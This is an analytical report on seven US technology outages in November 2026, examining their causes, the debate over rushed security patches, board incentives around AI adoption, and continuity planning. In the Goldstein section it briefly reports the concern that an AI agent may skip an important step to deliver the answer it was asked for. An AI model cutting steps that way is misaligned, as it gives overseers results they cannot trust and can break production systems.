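# Lessons for company boards and continuity planning from the November 2026 US outages

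## What failed between 12 and 17 November 2026, and why

The November 2026 US outages were seven technology failures in six days. Microsoft 365, a suite of email, document and meeting software, went down on Thursday 12 November. Workday, whose software employers use for personnel records, went down on Friday, and that afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country. The next week there were failures at United Airlines, at the bank JPMorgan Chase, on a classified National Security Agency (NSA) network, and at Apple.

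Seven outages on this scale in one week are unusual, and within days executives, former officials, analysts and journalists were telling companies what to learn from them. Some argued that boards had rewarded the adoption of AI and neglected reliability. Others wanted firms to rehearse a day without email or sign-in, or to reconsider how quickly they install software fixes. How good any of this advice is depends first on what broke.

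The failures had little technology in common. In *Six days, six outages*, a column for the trade site SiliconANGLE, Kerravala (2026) covers all of them except the NSA's and finds a different root cause each time. On Kerravala's reading, each organisation lost a critical dependency, meaning a system, supplier or connection that a given piece of work needs, and that work stopped. The column therefore distinguishes reliability, which is how rarely parts fail, from resilience, which is the ability to keep delivering an essential service when one does.

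The table gives the chronology in US Eastern time. Its figures come from Kerravala and from EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026), except for the time flights resumed, which comes from Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026).

| Date | Service | Duration and reach |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft 365 | 11:20 a.m. to 11:10 a.m. the next day; users in 74 countries and territories |
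| 13 November | Workday | More than 10,000 companies |
| 13 November | FAA | About 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m.; 17 of 22 en route control centres unstable |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Delayed departures across the company |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Much of the day; customers unable to log in or move money |
| Week of 16 November | NSA | Some internal systems, temporarily |
| 17 November | Apple | Resolved by 6 p.m.; iCloud, Apple Pay, the App Store and other services |

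### Microsoft 365

Microsoft explained this failure three times, and some of the lessons drawn from it rest on an explanation Microsoft later replaced. In the first explanation, a fault from a network capacity upgrade lay dormant until a later network change exposed it. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* repeated this version as late as 25 November. Microsoft had by then given customers a preliminary report on 15 November and a final one on 20 November. Both reports still include the dormant fault, but they describe something more ordinary in place of the "network change".

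Microsoft introduced the fault in July, in an update it had built for its network gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to services such as email. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, sets out the sequence from the preliminary report. The update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But the tests had concentrated on weaker hardware with fewer processor cores, and the fault was worse on newer machines with more cores. The fault was lock contention, in which tasks inside one Windows process had to queue for a resource that only one of them could use at a time. Under enough load, the queue used up the server's processor and memory, and the server stopped responding.

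Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions in its final report that increased the load on the servers on 12 November: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had shifted onto the gateways that serve Exchange Online (the email service), and North American traffic was at its peak. The preliminary report had attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's servers, to an unrelated issue from the day before. Microsoft considers all three conditions normal, even in combination, and they would have caused no disruption without the July fault. Because of that fault, the first servers locked up. The system moved their traffic to the next healthy servers, which then hit the same fault under a heavier load. Within two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive.

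The phrase "a later network change" loosely fits the shift of Teams traffic, but the defective code had been in place since the summer, which is also why the repair took so long. Microsoft had the standard tools for undoing a bad change: rollback, switches that turn off new features, and what it calls flighting, a form of staged rollout in which a change goes to a few systems first and spreads only if they stay healthy. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, wrote that none of these could quickly reverse a bug several months old. Engineers had to write a new update to restore the old behaviour. Meanwhile, waiting traffic overwhelmed servers again as soon as they came back, and Microsoft's automated recovery was not designed for a failure this broad.

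The official duration is 23 hours and 50 minutes, though few customers will have experienced an outage of exactly that length. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, counted nearly 18 hours for his own organisation. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report, Microsoft declared the incident over at 11:15 p.m. Eastern on 13 November, about twelve hours after the main impact ended, because clearing the backlog of email took the rest of the day. Kerravala, following the Associated Press, reports that the outage affected 74 "countries and territories", and Constantin gives the same number but calls them all countries. This figure measures geographic spread, not how many people lost their email.

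Some of the damage came to light only in the final report. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), which quotes the news site Neowin, Microsoft eventually delivered all queued business email, but some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired and bounced. The outage also delayed a security feature that removes malicious emails after delivery. The first notice to customers went out about 20 minutes after the widespread impact began, a long wait for an IT department trying to work out whether the fault is its own.

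### Workday

Workday's failure began in its disaster recovery system, which is meant to restore failed computer systems and data, often from a standby copy. Companies periodically test whether the standby would work. Such a test is safe only as long as the standby stays separate from the live ("production") systems.

On 13 November, the separation between Workday's recovery environment and its production databases failed. Digital Matters' *Workday Outage* (2026) traces the outage to a disaster recovery test that touched production data. By the next morning, Seyfferth (2026), in *Workday-Ausfall sperrt Beschäftigte aus ihren HR-Konten*, was citing a newspaper report that a backup test had triggered it. Kerravala describes an unintended connection between the two systems. The IT office of Florida Atlantic University, a Workday customer, made public a notice in which Workday attributed inconsistent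 production data to a problem in its recovery environment.

Workday then put all the production tenants on WD1 into maintenance while it investigated, which was the step most users noticed. A tenant is one customer's separate copy of the software, and WD1 is one of the groups of live systems on which Workday runs tenants. Much of the outage was therefore a deliberate precaution. Some records might have contradicted each other, and further editing could have made the damage harder to undo. The precaution also meant that customers whose own data was sound could lose access.

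The notice casts some doubt on the published counts of affected businesses. Phillips (2026), in *Workday outage means employees across thousands of businesses can't access accounts*, put the number at about 11,500, while Kerravala's list gave "more than 10,000". Both figures look more like Workday's total number of customers than the number on WD1. Thousands of employers probably lost access, but the exact number is uncertain.

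A recovery plan was of no use to those employers because the broken system belonged to somebody else. They needed business continuity, the plans and practice that let an organisation keep doing essential work while its normal systems are down. Company policies often pair recovery with continuity, but the Workday case shows why they need separate plans, because customers still have to manage their staff while the supplier restores the system.

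### The air traffic ground stop

At about 3:30 p.m. on Friday 13 November, communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres from which controllers guide aircraft between airports. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a nationwide ground stop, an order that holds departing flights on the ground. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m.

The explanation for the FAA ground stop kept changing for more than two weeks. On 14 November, Duffy spoke of a faulty router during routine maintenance (Boggs, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*, 2026). A day later, he said that routers' ability to broadcast data had been turned off, for reasons under investigation (ABC News, *Transportation Secretary Duffy says ATC routers' ability to broadcast data turned off*, 2026). By 18 November, he was blaming L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, although the cause was still unknown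 (Associated Press, *DOT Secretary Sean Duffy keeps blaming L3Harris after FAA ground stop*, 2026). The FAA's initial inquiry had identified two possible sources, a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris was installing a new router.

L3Harris published a much more specific account on 30 November, which Hanson reports. Put together with the FAA's figures, it gives roughly this sequence:

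1. L3Harris was moving the network from copper wire to fibre, a job it had more than 70 per cent finished, and had recently switched over one particular circuit.
2. The network contained two types of router that were incompatible with each other. The switch to fibre made the clash worse.
3. Messages multiplied until the system could not absorb them. The FAA counted 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second.
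4. The overloaded routers passed on inconsistent information, by Duffy's account, and the instability spread from centre to centre.

A separate backup might have contained the trouble at that point, but the FAA did not have one. Roda, citing an analysis by the trade publication BankInfoSecurity, notes that the agency's backup communications run on the same network as the main ones. The flood therefore reached both systems.

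Duffy and L3Harris agree about the flooding but differ on what began it. Duffy said that a single router, which the contractor was replacing, "started flooding other routers". L3Harris says that two kinds of equipment could not work together, and wants a software change from the manufacturer, which it did not name, as the lasting fix. The two versions call for different precautions. Better supervision of maintenance might have caught a bad router, but an incompatibility shows up only if somebody tests the two types together, on the new type of line, under load. Each party has an interest in its own version, because L3Harris's shares the blame with a supplier while Duffy's leaves it with the contractor. On 2 December, the date set for a Senate hearing on the ground stop, Duffy was still saying that the department must watch its contractors more closely (Associated Press, *Duffy says better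 oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*, 2026).

The FAA counted 12,462 cancelled flights on 13 November but cautioned that the ground stop did not cause all of them. Kerravala's list omits that caution, so the figure reads as if the failure caused every cancellation. It is better treated as an upper limit on the cancellations the failure caused that day, and it excludes flights that were only delayed. Boggs's vaguer claim that "thousands of flights" were disrupted is better supported.

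SMART, an AI system for planning air traffic, does not appear to have caused the ground stop. The FAA had extended it to the whole country only three days earlier, but Roda writes that officials did not link the rollout to the ground stop, and nothing in the L3Harris account involves SMART.

### United, Chase, the NSA and Apple

The remaining organisations disclosed far less. On 16 November, United pilots could not get the final aircraft weights and other data they need before take-off. The airline called it a technology issue, which does not identify the cause.

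JPMorgan Chase gave slightly more detail about its failure the same day, blaming a software bug in hardware that it runs on its own premises. The bank told the Associated Press that processing had returned to normal later that Monday. How many banks had outages is less clear than the headlines suggested. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, lists Bank of America and Wells Fargo alongside JPMorgan as having suffered outages that week. Kerravala mentions customers of other banks only as people who were doing business with Chase, and U.S. Bank said that its own systems were not directly affected, though a payment involving another institution might be late. Chase's outage therefore caused at least some of the trouble at other banks by disrupting their transfers with Chase.

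The NSA said that planned maintenance had temporarily affected some internal systems and that its mission-critical capabilities kept working. Apple attributed its 17 November outage to an internal update. It did not say what the update was for or how many people the outage affected.

### Whether an attack or rushed patches were to blame

With this many failures so close together, many people suspected an attack. Officials consistently said that they had no sign of one. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no evidence that the outages were connected to each other or to a malicious actor, EconoTimes reported. On 18 November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that nothing so far indicated they were related, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), which carried a Reuters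 report. Those were early statements, made while several inquiries were open. The later evidence backs them up, since the Microsoft report of 20 November and the L3Harris statement of 30 November both describe faults that needed no intruder. (There was one real intrusion that week. On 16 November somebody exploited a weakness in a sign-up page at the software company Optimizely and added malicious code to some customers' projects. Optimizely said this affected fewer than 5 per cent of its customers, and EconoTimes treats it as a separate incident.)

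A second explanation is better supported: hurried installation of software patches may have caused the outages. A patch repairs a flaw in software, often a security flaw. During 2026, AI models had become very good at finding such flaws, and the number of patches waiting to be installed had risen many times over.

The broadest form of this claim comes from three people familiar with private talks, who spoke to The Washington Sun. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, they said Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that the week's outages happened because rushed fixes for AI-found flaws (security weaknesses that an AI model discovered or helped to discover) had temporarily overwhelmed the systems. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, took a similar line in public, but his office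 made a narrower claim. A spokesperson told Fortune, in Forlini's article, that the botched installation of patches was linked to the NSA outage and to "the banking outages", but did not include Microsoft, Workday or the FAA.

These two reports may not be independent. The NSA would naturally brief Senator Warner, so his office and the Sun's sources could be passing on the same conversations. The story's original sources also had something to gain from it, since a bank that attributes an outage to the urgent threat of AI-assisted hackers gets more sympathy than one that admits to poor testing. This doesn't make the claim false, and the NSA and the banks are also the parties best placed to know.

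Their public statements are at least compatible with patching as the cause. The NSA cited "planned maintenance", which normally includes installing patches. Chase's "software bug" could have arrived in a patch the weekend before, or could have sat unnoticed for months as Microsoft's did. A source at one major bank told Reuters that the bank was rushing to deal with a wave of recent patches. Bank of America had disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws exposed by Anthropic's AI model Mythos. This circumstantial evidence shows that banks were patching under pressure, but not that the Chase hardware that failed had been patched.

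Several security executives took the same side. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, wrote that some of the outages were "a consequence of a deluge of patches", but did not say which. Yuval Itzchakov of A Security told Reuters that emergency patches can cause outages because they go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and alter components that everything else depends on. This explanation is plausible, but both men run companies that sell security products, and neither statement contains any details from inside the NSA or Chase.

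The evidence from the three failures with the fullest records points away from rushed security patches. Workday was testing its recovery systems, and L3Harris was replacing telephone-era lines. Microsoft's case is less clear, because the defect arrived in an update that a headline in The Register called a "fix". Microsoft has not described the update as a repair for a security flaw. Even if it was one, haste is a poor explanation. Microsoft load-tested the update, though on the wrong machines, and it then ran for more than three months before anything went wrong.

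According to the Wall Street Journal summary that Stanciuc cites, most of the organisations blamed system upgrades that had gone wrong. This category is broader than patches and fits the known facts better. Apple's internal update falls somewhere within it, but United's failure cannot be classified. For the NSA and Chase, the patch explanation is a credible second-hand account that nothing on record contradicts, and an incident report from either organisation would do much to confirm or refute it.

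## The view that boards rewarded AI adoption and neglected reliability

Rushed patches may have caused some of the November outages. Brett Goldstein (2026) argues more broadly, in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, that company boards asked their technology teams for AI and speed but paid too little attention to whether the underlying systems would keep running.

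Goldstein is a research professor at Vanderbilt University, where he advises the chancellor on national security and directs the Wicked Problems Lab, a research group. He was previously chief information officer of Chicago, chief technology officer of a hedge fund and a Pentagon official. Fortune published his piece as commentary on 3 December 2026, so the argument is his rather than the magazine's. The biography printed with it lists no company of his that would profit from the advice.

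### Goldstein's argument

Goldstein first notes that, by the organisations' own accounts, none of the outages was an attack. Routine work on live systems stopped email, payroll, banking and air traffic. He expects worse when hostile actors use AI to attack the same systems. In November, the NSA told organisations to patch newly found flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites, or go offline, and attackers were exploiting the flaws within days. At its strongest, the argument is that companies already break things during ordinary maintenance, and AI is about to make them do far more maintenance in far less time.

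He names four challenges:

1. Companies carry heavy technical debt, the future cost of shortcuts and postponed maintenance. For years their teams built new features and left stable, secure code for later.
2. Companies do not know what their vendors have done. A vendor may hold a security certification, but this reveals little about how its code would fare against an AI model that analyses code faster than any human auditor.
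3. Boards have created incentives that favour speed over stability, which Goldstein considers the most important of the four. For 18 months, he writes, the only question from above has been how much AI the company uses, and AI adoption is "probably" part of the chief technology officer's performance review. Some firms went on to "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and an AI model writes the software. He doubts that anybody checked whether the result was secure.
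4. The volume of security fixes has no precedent. Microsoft repaired nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in its November release, and Apple more than 300 in a single release in October.

Goldstein wants companies to match their use of AI with "an equal investment in stability, sustainability and security", not to stop using it. He also wants them to stop grading technology leaders on how much AI they have adopted. Uptime would be at least as good a measure. He wants a person who understands the system to approve whatever goes into production, because an AI agent may skip an important step to deliver the answer it was asked for.

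An unsigned Chinese digest, CFi.CN's *AI热潮掩盖技术债务风险 董事会需重塑安全ROI* (2026), appeared the same day and follows Goldstein's points closely without naming him. It adds fast patching, staged rollout and tested rollback to the remedies, and tells investors that the resilient companies will be those that can recover quickly from a disruption. These additions are unattributed, so they are only weak evidence of Goldstein's own views.

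Taken literally, "equal investment" means that a company that spends $10 million on AI should spend another $10 million on stability. But Goldstein also writes that "the plumbing gets the same budget conversation as the product", which requires only equal attention. This second reading is easier to defend, because a company's AI budget depends on what it hopes to gain from AI, and there is no reason for that amount to match the cost of making its payroll system dependable.

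### Why an avoided outage does not show up as a return

Return on investment is the gain from some spending, minus its cost, divided by the cost. A company can calculate it for a chatbot that answers 10,000 customer calls by counting the calls and pricing the staff time saved. It can't do the same for new standby equipment because, as Goldstein puts it, "Its return is the bad day that doesn't happen." After a quiet year, nobody can tell whether the equipment prevented a failure or whether no failure was coming.

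Suppose a stoppage would cost a company $2 million and has a 5 per cent chance of happening in any year. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. If better testing and a spare network link cut the chance to 2 per cent, the expected loss falls to $40,000, a saving of $60,000 a year. If these measures cost $50,000 a year, their expected return is 20 per cent.

On a dashboard, the same programme looks like a waste of money. It shows a cost of $50,000 and no gain in almost every year, and it looks even worse in the occasional year when a stoppage happens anyway. A rival that spends nothing has a 95 per cent chance of getting through any given year unharmed and about a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten. The spending raises the ten-year figure to about 82 per cent, a large improvement that no single company could detect from its own history. Distinguishing a 5 per cent annual risk from a 2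 per cent one by the usual statistical standards would require roughly 600 company-years of records from firms that spent the money and as many again from firms that did not.

The probabilities in the example are therefore guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the spending cuts the risk only from 5 to 4 per cent, the expected saving is $20,000 a year, which doesn't justify spending $50,000. But uncertainty about the reduction doesn't always weaken the case for spending. If the reduction is equally likely to be one percentage point or five, the average is still three points and the expected saving is still $60,000. A board can also calculate how much the programme must reduce the risk to pay for itself, which is at least 2.5 percentage points for a cost of $50,000 and a loss of $2 million. Judging whether it is likely to do that is easier than estimating the exact risk, although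 the people making the judgement are often the ones asking for the budget.

The calculation changes more when a stoppage could destroy the company. Suppose that nine stoppages in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $11 million. The average is still $2 million. But if the company can raise only $8 million at short notice, the tenth stoppage bankrupts it, and the owners lose a business worth, say, $50 million. The average cost is then $5.9 million, and the same three-point reduction in risk saves $177,000 a year.

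| Assumption | Yearly chance of a stoppage | Average cost | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% cut to 2% | $2 million | $60,000 |
| Spending helps less than hoped | 5% cut to 4% | $2 million | $20,000 |
| Company starts from a higher risk | 10% cut to 4% | $2 million | $120,000 |
| One stoppage in ten is fatal | 5% cut to 2% | $5.9 million | $177,000 |

Even $177,000 may understate the case for spending. Over 20 years, the chance of ruin in this example is about 9.5 per cent without the spending and 3.9 per cent with it. A bankrupt company can't make the money back in later years, so owners could sensibly pay more than the expected saving, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

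This supports Goldstein's claim that ordinary accounting undervalues stability, but not his advice to "fund it anyway" without a limit. In the original example, the programme is worth $60,000 a year to a company that could comfortably absorb the loss, so a board that spent $500,000 on it would waste most of the money. *4 Areas of Cyber Risk That Boards Need to Address*, an article from a cybersecurity research group at MIT, warns that overinvesting in cyber risk management can do as much harm as neglecting it.

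The same arithmetic weakens Goldstein's proposal to judge technology leaders on whether the company stays up. A leader who did nothing about the 5 per cent risk would pass in 19 years out of 20, while one who spent the money well could still fail through bad luck or because a supplier such as Workday went down. The test works better for small failures that happen every month, where a year's record reflects skill more than luck. For rare disasters, a board would have to judge the precautions directly.

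### What companies told KPMG

Goldstein's evidence that companies have neglected their foundations comes from a survey by the consultancy KPMG. He cites its findings that 40 per cent of US technology leaders reported weekly disruptions from weaknesses in foundational IT systems and that 62 per cent reported trade-offs in areas including security. Both figures are accurate, but the survey supports his argument less than they suggest.

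KPMG's *From automation to AI* (2026) covers 648 US respondents at organisations with revenue of more than $100 million. Separate results that KPMG (2026) published in January show that half of the respondents were top executives and the rest were one or two levels below, and that the fieldwork took place in July and August 2025. KPMG therefore conducted the survey more than a year before the outages, near the start of the 18 months in which, by Goldstein's account, boards asked only about AI.

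The 40 per cent agreed that flaws in their foundational systems disrupt "business as usual" every week. A year earlier, 58 per cent of 400 US respondents had agreed. Goldstein leaves out this fall of 18 percentage points. If KPMG drew comparable samples in both years, the fall is too large to be sampling error (the margin of error on the difference would be about six points), so weekly disruptions were probably becoming less common when KPMG asked. Forty per cent is still a large share, and higher than the global average. KPMG blames the disruptions on legacy systems and tight budgets.

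The statement behind the 62 per cent was that technology programmes, to be as cheap and fast as possible, make trade-offs that harm security, scalability and data standardisation. The worldwide figure was higher, at 69 per cent. The statement fits Goldstein's complaint about speed quite well, but it also covers cost-cutting, which is a different fault from enthusiasm for new technology. Neither statement mentions AI.

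Other answers in the survey support Goldstein's argument better. Only 31 per cent of the US respondents said they were running AI at scale with a return across several uses, down from 35 per cent a year earlier, yet 79 per cent expected to reach that stage within 12 months. Executives who promise that much progress in a year are likely to press others to deliver it. The cost of fixing technical debt kept 56 per cent from investing in new technology, by their own account. This suggests that old systems compete with new projects for money, as Goldstein says, although here the old systems were taking money from the new projects.

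The budget figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that boards cared only about AI. Among US respondents, 81 per cent planned to raise spending on AI and automation, and the same share planned to raise spending on cybersecurity. However, the figures don't show how large the increases were, and security is only part of reliability.

More recent KPMG research complicates the picture. *KPMG survey finds AI shift to governance & security* (Sugue, 2026) reported in October that, in a survey of 2,131 senior leaders in 20 countries, organisations expanding their use of AI had begun to pay more attention to governance, security and financial oversight. Later that month, THE Journal's *Survey* (2026) reported a KPMG finding that relatively few organisations consistently measure whether the benefits of AI justify its costs. If so, the headline on Goldstein's commentary slightly misidentifies what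 boards overlooked, because many were not measuring the return on AI. They may have been measuring how much AI the company used, which is closer to what he says in the text.

KPMG's report recommends going "back to basics" before pursuing new technology. KPMG advises companies on both AI and technical debt, so it would have services to sell whichever one its clients decided was their problem.

### Whether AI makes software less stable

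Goldstein's third challenge depends on the factual claim that companies which push AI into software development end up with less stable systems. The longest-running evidence comes from DORA, a research programme at Google that surveys software teams every year. It distinguishes throughput (how quickly teams deliver changes) from stability (how seldom those changes go wrong). Low stability does not necessarily mean outages, because engineers may repair a failed change before any customer notices it.

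In DORA's 2024 data, each 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5 per cent fall in throughput and a 7.2 per cent fall in stability, according to *AI Impact Brief*, a marketing page that summarises the research. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that the next year's research found AI now improved throughput, "but often at the cost of stability". Google, which runs DORA, sells AI tools for writing software, so it had no commercial reason to look for this result, which makes it more believable.

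The 2025 study still has limits. Google's *State of AI-assisted software development* (2025) is based on qualitative data and a survey carried out between 13 June and 21 July 2025. An online copy, DORA's *2025年AI辅助软件开发状况报告* (2025), reports a sample of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, 90 per cent of whom used AI at work, while the version on Google's site gives 95 per cent. Either way, the sample had very few non-users, so the study can compare heavy users with light users but cannot show how either group differs from people who don't use AI. Heavy users may also differ from light users in other ways. For example, a team whose managers want everything immediately will probably adopt AI quickly and test too little. The AI models of mid-2025 were also much weaker than those that companies use now.

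Harvey, who leads DORA, gave TechTarget an explanation close to Goldstein's. He said there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second". On that view, the pressure is the main cause, and a company that adopted AI without that pressure might avoid much of the damage.

AI can also reduce stability without writing worse code than people do, if it leads teams to make larger or more frequent changes. *AI Impact Brief* quotes the researcher Laura Tacho, who attributes the added risk to "batch size" and not to "garbage code". When a team changes more code at once, more can go wrong, and the fault is harder to find. At the music service Spotify, AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes merged into the company's software each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). If a team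 goes from 100 changes a month with a 5 per cent failure rate to 200 with a 6 per cent failure rate, its monthly failures rise from five to twelve.

The rise from 5 to 6 per cent comes from a model in DORA's 2026 report on the return on AI, as described in the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). The post also cites two much larger increases from the report: incidents per pull request (a proposed change to shared code) rose 242 per cent, and monthly incidents rose nearly 60 per cent. These two figures cannot describe the same teams over the same period. If incidents per pull request rose to 3.4 times their earlier level while monthly incidents rose to only 1.6 times theirs, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet the post says that teams were doing more work. The figures presumably come from different groups of companies or different ways of counting.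 All three suggest that stability fell, but the size of the effect is unknown.

Other data from 2026 come mostly from companies that sell tools to software teams. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports two examples. In a June survey of 200 engineering leaders by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, 94 per cent rated AI-generated code as better than human code at review, but 78 per cent reported more production incidents traceable to it. Such incidents would increase as AI wrote more of the code, even if each line were safer than before. The analytics firm Faros AI, using records from 22,000 developers, found that changes merged without review had risen by 31.3 per cent. As paddo points out, neither study follows a reviewed change through to a later failure, so the causal claim is unproven.

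CircleCI, which runs automated building and testing for software teams, analysed more than 28 million runs. daily.dev's summary, *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, reports that average throughput rose 59 per cent in a year, but almost all of the gain went to the top 5 per cent of teams, and AI-generated code broke more often and took longer to fix. This unevenness matches DORA's main conclusion that AI is an amplifier, improving well-run organisations and making struggling ones worse. Discussing DORA's 2026 report in DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), one of the hosts said that AI without engineering excellence "just scales your problems". DORA's report also describes a dip in productivity for the first one to three months, before output climbs.

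Together, the studies make it likely that rapid adoption of AI has made software less stable in many companies, mainly those with weak testing and review. Some large firms have taken the risk seriously. Spotify responded to its extra changes by reviewing its controls, including testing and the ability to roll changes back. In March 2026, Fortune relayed a report that Amazon had held a mandatory meeting about AI-related incidents and incidents with a "high blast radius", in which one mistake breaks many other things. But none of the studies recorded what boards rewarded, so Goldstein's claim that board incentives led to unstable software is still an inference, though a reasonable one.

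The research also shows that his demand that a knowledgeable person approve every change would be difficult to meet. Skilled reviewers are already in short supply. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by the toolmaker JetBrains in which teams described pressure on reviews and concerns about reliability. A company that went from 100 changes a month to 200 would need to double its reviewing time or let reviewers approve changes they had barely read. Companies probably have to reserve human approval for the riskiest changes and use automated tests and staged rollout for the rest.

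### The case for adopting AI faster

Some commentators think companies are making the opposite mistake. In *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*, published in Fortune in September, Lichtenberg (2026) argued that adoption was already far too slow and blamed caution and poor recruitment. KPMG's figures give this view some support, because the share of US firms running AI at scale and seeing a return had slipped.

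Refusing to adopt AI can also cause a loss that no dashboard shows. Suppose that the company in the earlier example could save $500,000 a year by using AI throughout its software development, but that doing so would raise the yearly chance of a $2 million stoppage from 5 to 7 per cent. The extra risk costs $40,000 a year in expectation, or $118,000 if one stoppage in ten is fatal. A board that refused would give up far more in savings than it avoided in expected losses. This example is invented, like the first, and a small enough saving or a large enough risk would reverse the answer. But it shows that reduced stability alone is not enough to condemn AI adoption, and that boards need to compare the added risk with the gain.

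Companies may also need AI for the maintenance that Goldstein wants. If attackers use AI models to find flaws, a team that searches and repairs its code by hand will fall behind. In the same report, KPMG's consultants disagree about how much AI helps with technical debt. Jeoung Oh describes generative AI as a new toolkit for dealing with it faster and more cheaply, while Matteo Colombo says AI "is not necessarily solving tech debt".

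Slowing down does not make a system safe either. Two Netflix employees, Prachi Jain and Sandhya Narayan, prepared a talk called *The Freeze Paradox* (QCon San Francisco, 2026) about the habit of freezing all software changes after an incident. It was scheduled for 16 November, the day that United and Chase failed. According to the abstract, bugs and security holes stay open during a freeze, and when it ends a backlog of changes reaches the live systems all at once. A freeze therefore also creates the large-batch problem.

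The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. Goldstein tells companies to "keep innovating", and the case for faster adoption doesn't require a firm to neglect testing. Samantha Gloede, head of AI risk at KPMG, writes in *Boards must avoid sleepwalking into the AI era* (2026) that corporate governance was built for a predictable, deterministic world, whereas AI is probabilistic, fast-moving and already embedded in companies' core processes. If so, many boards have to manage the risk whatever they decide about further adoption. The two sides still disagree about what a board should do when it lacks the resources for both faster adoption and better testing. Lichtenberg's argument favours adoption, while Goldstein's implies that some AI projects should wait until the company can change its systems safely.

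### Old faults and routine work

A more direct objection is that none of the causes Goldstein lists (a months-old fix, a router installation, a disaster recovery test and a software bug) is an AI project. Roda notes that nobody has linked the Microsoft or FAA failures to AI. Goldstein offers no evidence from inside any of the organisations that pursuing AI had drawn money or attention away from the system that broke. The FAA is also a government agency, so a lesson about corporate boards and their returns does not fit it well.

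Two of the best-documented failures are also a problem for his remedy, because they were caused by work meant to make systems more dependable. L3Harris was replacing old lines, which is a way of reducing technical debt, and Workday was testing its recovery system. A bigger budget would have helped only if the companies had spent it on making that work safer, for instance by testing the two types of router together or by keeping the recovery system properly separate.

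Approval by a knowledgeable person might not have helped much either. Microsoft's July update had passed load tests that were run on the wrong machines, and an expert reading the results would have had little reason to reject it. Goldstein's warning about vendors concerns a different danger. Scanning Workday's code for security flaws would not have shown a customer that a recovery test could reach live data.

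If the objection is right, Goldstein can't claim that the outages showed the harm of rewarding AI adoption. His claim is strongest for the NSA and the banks, where, according to second-hand accounts, the outages were caused by rushed fixes to flaws that AI had found. Even there, the pressure came from the number of flaws AI had found, which is his fourth challenge, not from executives' enthusiasm for chatbots.

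He keeps the argument about returns, which would hold even for a company that had never used AI. Load tests on newer machines or a separate backup network, for example, bring no visible gain until they are needed. He also still forecasts that if companies make twice as many changes with the same safeguards, they will have more outages like those in November, whether or not AI contributed to the November ones. Ordinary changes caused most of the failures whose causes are known, and AI is increasing the number of ordinary changes, both by writing code and by finding flaws that somebody must repair. Roda reaches a similar view from the Microsoft and FAA cases, where existing safeguards neither detected nor contained the problem.

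## The view that companies should plan for a whole service to disappear

Goldstein wants companies to spend more on keeping their systems running. Other commentators assume that some service will fail anyway, and ask how a company would work without it. They are less concerned with the cause of an outage than with the stoppage, since no customer of Microsoft or Workday could have prevented either failure.

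### Preparing for the stoppage, whatever its cause

Kerravala calls outages a certainty and wants companies to plan for losing an entire service, not just a server or a data centre. His advice applies the distinction between reliability and resilience. A service that is down for one day a year is available 99.7 per cent of the time, which is decent reliability, but that percentage doesn't measure whether a customer's staff could take orders on the missing day. The usual technical safeguards deal with smaller failures by having a spare server take over from a broken one, or a second data centre take over from one that has lost power. On 12 November, Microsoft's healthy servers took over from the locked ones, but then hit the same bug.

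Companies may have neglected this kind of planning because the cloud normally works so well. In *When the cloud goes quiet, does your business keep moving?*, Ramawoothar (2026) asks whether they have become as good at preparing to lose the cloud as they have at moving to it. He suspects that many confuse having a backup with being able to keep operating. A firm can have a safe copy of every contract and still be unable to open one on the day a customer asks about it. Ramawoothar is a director of First Technology, a South African IT company that issued the article and uses it to promote its continuity assessments. Even so, he says that the answer isn't necessarily to spend millions on duplicate systems, and that a few hours of disruption don't justify a whole new technology environment.

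A company can depend on services that its suppliers and customers use, even if it doesn't use them itself. In *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack*, an article for the trade publication TechTarget, Kerner (2026) reported that the outage disrupted businesses that were not Microsoft customers, and that some enterprises telephoned the customers and partners who were. Running its own email on Google does little to help a company during a Microsoft outage if it needs an answer from a supplier that runs on Microsoft.

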